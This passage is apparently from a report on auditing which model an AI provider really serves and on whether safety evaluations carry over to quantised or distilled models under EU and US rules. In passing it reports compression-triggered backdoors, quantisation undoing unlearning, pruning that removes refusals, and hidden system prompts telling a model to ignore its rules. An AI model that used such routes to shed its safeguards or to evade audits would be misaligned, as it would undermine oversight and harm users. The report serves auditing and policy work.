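| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse replies to 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code |
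| Compiler bug in the selection of tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly others | The most likely token sometimes dropped out |

Anthropic attributes none of these faults to quantisation, and says that it never lowers quality because of demand. Numerical precision did contribute to the compiler bug. Some operations calculated probabilities in 16 bits and others in 32, so their results could differ on which token was most likely. When Anthropic fixed that mismatch, it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.

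The effect depended on where people bought access. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. The other two bugs affected neither platform. On Anthropic's own service, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a much worse model than others under the same name.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and such faults are even harder to detect for an outsider who sees only the model's text.

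Complaints returned in April 2026, when some heavy users of Claude Code cancelled their subscriptions. Fortune (2026) reports that an AMD executive called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that Anthropic again published a postmortem. Complaints can show that something has changed, but not whether the provider quantised the model, altered a setting or introduced a bug.

Some providers quantise models openly, as Baseten did with Kimi K2 Thinking, but a provider could also secretly serve a different model, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing.

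### Comparing replies with a reference

A user can't reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could name their family or developer, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. A system prompt could also make them claim to be a different model. Text classifiers trained to distinguish the replies of 8-bit models from those of the originals were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

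Comparing many replies at once works better. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced model equality testing, whose null hypothesis is that an endpoint and a trusted copy of the model produce the same distribution of replies. Cai and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Send the same prompts to both, with the same settings.
2. For each pair of replies, count the positions at which they have the same token. Call this count *k*.
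3. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)], where *x* and *x*′ are replies from the endpoint, *y* and *y*′ are replies from the trusted copy, and E is the average.
4. Shuffle the replies between the two groups many times. Reject the null hypothesis if at most 5 per cent of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one.

If replies from the same source agree at 20 positions on average, and replies from different sources agree at 18, the statistic is 20 + 20 − (2 × 18) = 4. When Cai and colleagues replaced smaller models with 8-bit versions, the test detected the change less than 20 per cent of the time, and often only about 5 per cent, the same as its false-alarm rate.

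The rank-based uniformity test makes better use of each API call. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint once each and generate 100 replies to every prompt with a local copy of the model. They score each reply by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' positions in the local model's list of tokens, ordered from most to least likely. If the endpoint's reply scores higher than 63 of the 100 local ones, its rank is 0.63. When the two models are the same, the 100 ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, which can be checked with a standard test of uniformity.

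Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies that came from a quantised substitute from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range:

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4 bits | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8 bits | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral 7B, 8 bits | 4.9% | 9.0% |
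| Gemma 2 9B, 8 bits | 4.9% | 4.3% |

A test that could not tell the models apart would score about 5 per cent, so both tests could barely detect 8-bit versions. This is less worrying because most studies have found that 8-bit versions behave most like the originals. Hidden system prompts that tell a model to ignore its rules were much easier to detect, and the rank-based test averaged 86 to 90 per cent on them.

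On live services, the rank-based test distinguished two providers' Llama endpoints from a local copy at least 96 per cent of the time. This shows that the endpoints differed from the copy, but not why. At another provider, the two-sample test rejected a Mistral endpoint every time because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. After the researchers restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21 per cent.

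### Honest providers also differ

The missing space illustrates the main difficulty with these tests. They check whether an endpoint matches one reference, but an honest provider may run the right weights with a different temperature or system prompt. Mei and colleagues therefore use a composite null hypothesis, that at least one legitimate configuration of the claimed model could have produced the replies. They build it from 16 to 19 configurations with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and precisions.

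Their audit starts by running each reply through a local copy of the claimed model and scoring how surprising it is:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t* (its negative log-probability), *H*ₜ is the expected surprisal at that position under the model, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal. A reply with a surprisal of 58 nats, against an expected 40 and a standard deviation of 5, scores 3.6. The auditor then picks the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero. This removes much of the effect of honest settings, which tend to shift all the replies together, but replies from another model still stand out individually. Finally, the auditor counts the replies that score above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a limit that every honest configuration would stay within in 95 per cent of audits.

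Mei and colleagues simulated audits of 200 requests in which a different model answered 10 per cent of the requests. The detection rate was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting, with a median of 99 per cent. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each of 26 honest endpoints. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. When the researchers calibrated the two older tests on the same honest configurations, neither test detected any of the substitutions they tried at the 10 per cent rate.

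The audit's results depend heavily on the choice of configurations. If these had not included repetition and presence penalties, the audit would have flagged Alibaba's own endpoint 27 per cent of the time. The 26 endpoints also exclude those that served 4-bit weights, ignored the requested temperature or openly added a system prompt. One endpoint that openly added a system prompt failed 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones. The audit almost always missed the model's previous release when that release ran on its developer's platform and wrote long replies. Even when a quarter of 400 replies came from the previous release, the audit detected the substitution 7 per cent of the time.

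### Closed models and resellers

Auditors can't run a local copy of closed models such as Claude and GPT, which many people buy through resellers. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead use the developer's official API as the reference, and compare answers to questions at the edge of what the model knows. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gives the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane as 126 °C. A wrong answer would work just as well, as long as the model gives it consistently and other models don't.

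1. Have the official API propose obscure numerical facts, and keep the questions that it answers consistently.
2. Ask it these questions again, count the changed answers, and calculate a 99 per cent upper confidence limit for its rate of disagreement with itself.
3. Put the questions to the reseller's endpoint. The null hypothesis is that its mismatch rate is no higher than that limit, and the auditor rejects it if the observed number of mismatches would have a probability below 5 per cent.

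GPT-5.4 changed its answer to about five of 317 questions, or 1.6 per cent. This gives an upper limit of about 4.1 per cent, and a reseller's endpoint fails the audit at roughly 20 mismatches.

Among 16 models, Fang and colleagues detected all 155 substitutions by a model from the same price tier or a lower one. They had no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model or in 28 later ones, which by the rule of three puts the false-alarm rate below about 7 per cent. One audit cost 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.6 and 67 cents for GPT-6 Astra, and preparing questions for six flagship models cost $7.07 in total. When a reseller substituted only some replies, two rounds of questions detected it 95 per cent of the time once the substituted share reached 15 to 55 per cent, depending on the models.

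The researchers also added role prompts and retrieved documents to endpoints that served the advertised model, and varied the temperature. Their own test raised no false alarms in 30 trials, while their version of the two-sample test raised 29. The two-sample test was designed for matching settings, and this result shows how much it depends on them.

Across eleven reseller platforms, 12 of 42 endpoints were inconsistent with the official model, and 10 of those 12 claimed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. On one platform, 47.9 per cent of the Opus answers did not match the official model's, compared with 4.3 per cent when the official model was compared with itself. Seven platforms sold Opus at two prices, and the cheaper version failed on five of them, while the more expensive version failed on one. This pattern fits cost-cutting, but some results were close to the threshold, and Fang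 and colleagues say independent evidence would be needed to find the causes.

Reference answers can also go out of date. GLM-5's rate of disagreement with its stored answers rose from 4.2 to 16.5 per cent in six months, so an auditor using old answers could accuse an honest reseller of serving a different model.

These audits are poor at detecting quantisation. Mei and colleagues count some 8-bit and 4-bit versions as legitimate, and Fang and colleagues' main test flagged none of nine quantised endpoints. A more sensitive question-by-question comparison distinguished four of the nine from their references. Ignoring quantisation makes sense for a buyer who suspects a reseller of replacing Claude with a cheaper model, but a 4-bit version that has lost many of its refusals could pass the same audit.

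### Evidence that needs files or cooperation

A provider that recognises an auditor's questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Fang and colleagues use ordinary-looking questions and replace them regularly, but acknowledge that this can't stop a provider that recognises every one. Stronger evidence requires the model's files or the provider's help:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Cost | Whom the user has to trust |
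|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The downloaded file is the one that the publisher listed | Very little | Whoever published the hash |
| Recomputed replies | The claimed model could have written the sampled replies | Rerunning a sample, and keeping records | The auditor and the source of the reference weights |
| Hardware attestation | A protected chip ran a particular program and weights | Special hardware and some loss of speed | The chip's maker and whoever inspected the program |
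| Cryptographic proof | The reply follows from a fixed set of weights | Very heavy computation for a large model | The proof's design and software, and whoever matched the weights to the model's name |

A hash can confirm a download, including a quantised one, but only if the publisher lists a hash for that exact file.

Recomputation requires the provider to record prompts, settings and replies so that an auditor can run a random sample through a trusted copy of the model. Checking a reply is much faster than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished reply at once. If a different model produced 10 per cent of the replies, and the auditor can recognise each of these, checking 30 replies has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The provider must not know in advance which replies the auditor will check. The auditor also has to allow some tolerance for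 rounding differences, and a lightly quantised model may fall within it. Fixing the order of additions, as Thinking Machines did, would allow exact comparisons on matching hardware and software. For a closed model, the auditor needs access to the weights or has to rely on the developer to check.

Hardware attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip. The chip computes a hash of the program and data it has loaded, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A developer could publish the hash of the model it evaluated without revealing the weights, and attestation could then show that the service runs the same weights. Cai and colleagues consider this promising, but it works only if providers adopt the necessary hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. This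 requires less trust in hardware, but Cai and colleagues describe the overhead for large models as substantial.

A model with the correct weights can still give incorrect replies. Two of Anthropic's 2025 bugs corrupted the choice of tokens after the model had loaded, so a hash of the weights would not have detected them. Attestation would have certified the faulty program too, because it confirms which software ran, not whether it works.

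None of this evidence shows that the identified model is safe. For example, a matching hash for DeepSeek's R1-0528 would confirm only that the user has the model that did badly in CAISI's jailbreak test.

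## When does an evaluation carry over to a modified model?

Knowing which version a provider runs is of limited use if nobody has tested that version. The user then has to rely on a test of a related model, and the reasoning goes like this:

1. The evaluated model, A, passed a safety test.
2. Someone made the modified model, B, from A.
3. The modification did not change what the test measured by enough to alter the result.
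4. B would therefore pass the test as well.

Good records can settle the first two steps. The third is harder, because it depends on the modification, the test and how narrowly A passed. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 50 per cent on a test of weapons knowledge and A scores 20 per cent. B would have to gain 30 percentage points to fail, which quantisation is very unlikely to cause. But if A complied with 0.9 per cent of harmful requests and the limit was 1 per cent, a change too small for most tests to detect could make B fail.

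### Abilities, refusals and rare failures

The third step has the most support when the evaluation measures abilities. In Red Hat's tests, quantised models kept nearly all of the originals' scores, and compression more often reduces an ability than improves it. So if experts find that A can't help a novice make a weapon, B probably can't either. The evidence is strongest when the experts test A with its safeguards removed, because the result then doesn't depend on B refusing as often as A does.

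An evaluation of the original model does not always carry over to the modified one. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits has restored knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, and researchers have built models that misbehave only after compression. A smaller model can also be better than its parent at a particular task, as the Ministral models are at mathematics.

The evidence that an evaluation carries over is much weaker for refusals, except perhaps at 8 bits. A 4-bit version can refuse less often without a drop in its quality scores, so someone has to test that version directly, and then there is no need to argue from the original model's results. The same is true of a distilled student.

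For rare failures, it might seem enough to show that the two models make almost the same predictions. Total variation does give a strict limit. If TV is the total variation between the two models' distributions over whole replies, then for any kind of failure

P(B fails) ≤ P(A fails) + TV

For replies of *n* tokens, TV is at most *n* times the average token-by-token total variation, measured on text that A writes. This average would have to be below 1 in 3 million to guarantee that B's failure rate on 300-token replies exceeds A's by at most 1 in 10,000.

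Real quantised models are nowhere near this. The "distribution-lossless" version of Qwen3-8B could differ from the original in its most likely token at up to 4 per cent of positions, which suggests an average total variation of about 0.04. The limit then reaches 1 after 25 tokens and no longer constrains B's failure rate. That rate may well be the same as A's, but showing this would require a large number of tests on B.

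A compressed model can also be more likely to comply with harmful requests but less able to help with them. Suppose the original model complies with 10 per cent of harmful requests and half of those replies are accurate enough to be useful, so 5 per cent of requests get useful help. If the compressed model complies with 20 per cent and 45 per cent of those replies are useful, the figure rises to 9 per cent. The loss of ability would offset the extra compliance only if it halved the share of useful replies, and good 4-bit methods reduce ability far less than that.

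### What the EU Code of Practice covers

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The safety chapter's drafters say in *AI Act Documents* that they assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

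The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which publish many of the models that other people quantise, are not on the list. They still have to comply with the AI Act, but can do so in other ways.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines "model" broadly enough to include quantised, pruned and distilled models, though it doesn't mention these techniques by name. The glossary entry allows for many versions of one model, such as those with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In risk assessment, the word generally refers to all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards,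 and those in wide use. A 4-bit version that millions of people use would therefore count.

Developers need not fully evaluate every version, because they don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". They must describe each version they release and explain how its risks and safeguards differ from those of the other versions. They also commit to lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points they choose in the model's life. A developer could make quantisation one of those points, but the Code doesn't require it.

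Measure 7.6 covers changes after the first assessment. A developer has to update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting the risks no longer holds in some important respect. One example is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities (its behavioural tendencies). A large drop in refusals would seem to qualify. If the developer made the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. But a developer that has never tested refusals in a 4-bit version may have no grounds to think anything changed.

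### "Similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2.2 of the chapter comes closest to the carry-over argument. A developer may treat one model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full assessment, or that was on the market before the chapter appeared. The comparison is between single versions, so the developer could compare a quantised version with the full-precision one. For each systemic risk, the model has to meet three conditions:

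| Condition | How a 4-bit version with weaker refusals might fare |
|---|---|
| The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen | Likely to pass |
| Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or minor differences | Likely to pass, because its abilities are usually slightly lower |
| There is no known difference, and no other reasonable ground, that suggests a material increase in risk | Fails if the developer knows about the weaker refusals |

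The second condition makes sense only for tests of ability, because a lower score on a refusal test would mean a less safe model. If it were the only condition, a model that had lost a little ability and most of its safeguards would pass.

The third condition is meant to prevent this. It explicitly covers differences in propensities and safety mitigations, and the developer has to leave a margin for measurement error. A developer that had read the studies of 4-bit models might find it hard to claim that it had no reasonable grounds for concern. But the condition refers to *known* differences and doesn't explicitly require a refusal test that would reveal them. Adding one would fix much of the problem with little extra work. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed a related change to risk evaluation in general, which would combine capability-based triggers with safety benchmarks,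 though it describes the current benchmarks as still in development.

With this status, the developer no longer has to arrange tests by independent outside evaluators, give outside researchers free access for monitoring, or publish a summary of its report. The developer still has to assess the model's risks before release.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller models, it has little left to do for them. Relying on the Opus evaluation in this way is a reasonable use of limited expertise if all three models run behind the same filters. The case is weaker when the company publishes a small model's weights, because users can then run the model without those filters.

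### Who is responsible for a modified model?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) name distillation and quantisation as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. To resolve this, the Commission treats everything the original provider does after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The law firm Orrick, in its commentary *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), interprets this to mean that the provider's own later changes never create a new model.

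A company that quantises its own model does not have to register a new model, but its existing duties extend to the quantised version. It has to keep the documentation up to date and continue to assess systemic risk. A student model that the company trains from random weights is harder to classify, because it has its own large training run.

The Commission applies a different test when someone else modifies the model. In principle, the modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. In July 2026, Mayer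 Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ operations as the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

Quantisation uses a tiny fraction of this. The guidelines estimate the computation used to train an ordinary large language model as 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Calibration mostly involves running the model over text, which takes about 2 × *P* × *D*, where *D* is now the number of calibration tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights and GPTQ's usual 262,144 calibration tokens, that is about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations.

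| Work | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| Calibrating a 70-billion-weight model on 262,144 tokens | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Fine-tuning it on 800,000 replies of 10,000 tokens each | 3 × 10²¹ |
| A third of the 10²³ threshold | 3 × 10²² |
| A third of its original training on 15 trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| A third of the 10²⁵ threshold | 3 × 10²⁴ |

The modifier would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of a third of the original training. The calibration falls short of this by a factor of more than 50 million, and even the fine-tuning, which is on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 distillation, falls short by a factor of about 600.

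The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold. Its *General FAQ* explains that modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. But the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to the effect on its safeguards. For example, Wei and colleagues broke a Llama model's refusals with a form of pruning that takes very little computation. The guidelines call the one-third rule indicative and leave room for case-by-case judgement, so the Commission could argue that such a change significantly raised systemic risk. It is unlikely to argue this against a company that publishes an ordinary 4-bit conversion.

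The rules for counting computation also treat pruned and distilled models differently. If a new model starts from existing weights, as a pruned model does, the computation that produced those weights counts towards its total. Computation spent on training a distillation teacher doesn't count, but computation used to generate private training data with a model does, including data the developer later throws away.

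Suppose one company trains a teacher with 100 billion weights, using 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A second company trains a student with 8 billion weights from random values on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²³ operations. It also uses a copy of the teacher to generate 1 trillion tokens of private data, which adds 2 × 10²³. The total is about 7 × 10²³, far below the threshold of 10²⁵. If the second company had instead pruned the teacher and retrained it, the total would have included the teacher's 2 × 10²⁵. The law would presume systemic risk for the pruned model but not for the student, even if the two had the same abilities. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

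The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### American laws and developers' own rules

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law sets no numerical test for a substantial modification. Large developers have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could treat similar 4-bit versions differently.

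The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, so the law that takes effect in 2027 may differ from the June wording.

Developers' own rules can be one-sided in the same way as the benchmark condition in the EU Code. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered distilled models that showed unexpectedly large gains in capability. A distilled model with weaker refusals and no new abilities would not meet that description.

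Readers also need to know which version a developer tested. xAI's statement that it tested a "near-final" checkpoint of Grok 4 Fast is useful but doesn't include what changed afterwards. In the EU, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a more detailed documentation form, on which developers list the publicly available versions, name any earlier models they modified, and supply evidence of authenticity where they have it, such as a file hash or the address of an online service. The authorities can request that evidence, but the form doesn't mark it as information for companies that build products on the model. Many open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they carry systemic risk.

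### The Llama 4 leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released an open model, Llama 4 Maverick. Meta reported that Maverick scored 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one, which put it in second place. Meta also noted that the score was for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version that people could download.

After complaints, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its policy, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked about 32nd.

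Both versions were called Maverick and came from the same company in the same month, yet one version's results were badly misleading about the other. The case didn't involve quantisation or pruning, and the leaderboard measures what people like, not safety. Meta had disclosed the difference, though few readers who saw only the ranking would have noticed. LMArena could settle the matter because it could test the public version, but outsiders may never be able to make that comparison with a closed model.

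### What would retesting cost?

In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) recommends that developers retest quantised models for bias in open-ended answers and that evaluations record the precision and configuration of the version tested. Ferrara also recommends that test suites used for anything like certification include long, open-ended answers in more than one language.

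The requests come from his own experiments on open models, including a Qwen model with 27 billion weights and a Gemma model with 31 billion, in which he changed only the precision of the weights. The quantised models still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests. But when he asked open questions, such as whether to enforce a strict schedule at workshops in Lisbon and Havana, a judge model found stereotypes in 24 to 27 per cent of the answers.

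That rate hardly varied with the level of compression, and the article gives no separate figure for the uncompressed models, so it doesn't show that quantisation caused the stereotypes. Ferrara accepts that his claim of a steady rise in bias with compression is less certain and depends on the judge, although he later writes of users getting a "measurably more biased" model. His evidence better supports the third request, because the short tests missed a fault that appeared in longer answers. His finding that refusals survived should also be read with caution, because other researchers have measured large losses of refusals in other quantised models.

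Recording the configuration takes almost no effort and would prevent the kind of confusion that Meta caused. Ferrara reports that precision labels understated the actual compression by a factor of 3 to 14 in the models he examined, although the article doesn't explain the calculation. A useful record would include the file's hash, the quantisation method, the precision of the key-value cache, the prompt template and the sampling settings.

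Retesting costs more, but how much depends on the kind of test. Suppose quantisation flips 5 per cent of refusal decisions, and a developer wants an 80 per cent chance of showing that the overall refusal rate has stayed within 1 percentage point of the original. The formula for equivalence tests gives about 4,300 requests. At 500 tokens per reply, that is about 2.15 million tokens per version, or 43 million for twenty versions. Generating them would cost about $43 at $1 per million tokens. A judge model would add to this, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of training.

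Open-ended tests in several languages also take little compute to run. A thousand prompts in each of eight languages, with 1,000-token answers, would produce 8 million tokens per version. Checking the labels takes more effort. Judge models make mistakes, as the classifier in Hua and colleagues' bias study did, so a developer would need people who can recognise a stereotype in each language to check at least a sample.

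Expert testing is much harder to repeat. Samwald and colleagues suggest that evaluators need at least 20 working days for most systemic risks and methods. At that rate, one team testing twenty versions in turn would need 400 working days, longer than many models stay current. It makes more sense to reserve expert tests for the most capable version with its safeguards removed, and to run automated refusal and open-ended tests on every released version. If the automated tests show a marked change, or the developer has used unlearning to remove a dangerous ability, experts should examine that version too.

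Developers can't test every conversion others publish, but they can test the common 4-bit formats before releasing the weights. The company that publishes a conversion can run the remaining tests. VESSL reran four ability benchmarks on its version of Kimi K3, and a refusal test would have added little to the cost. Under the Commission's one-third rule, such a company would normally have no duty to run a refusal test.
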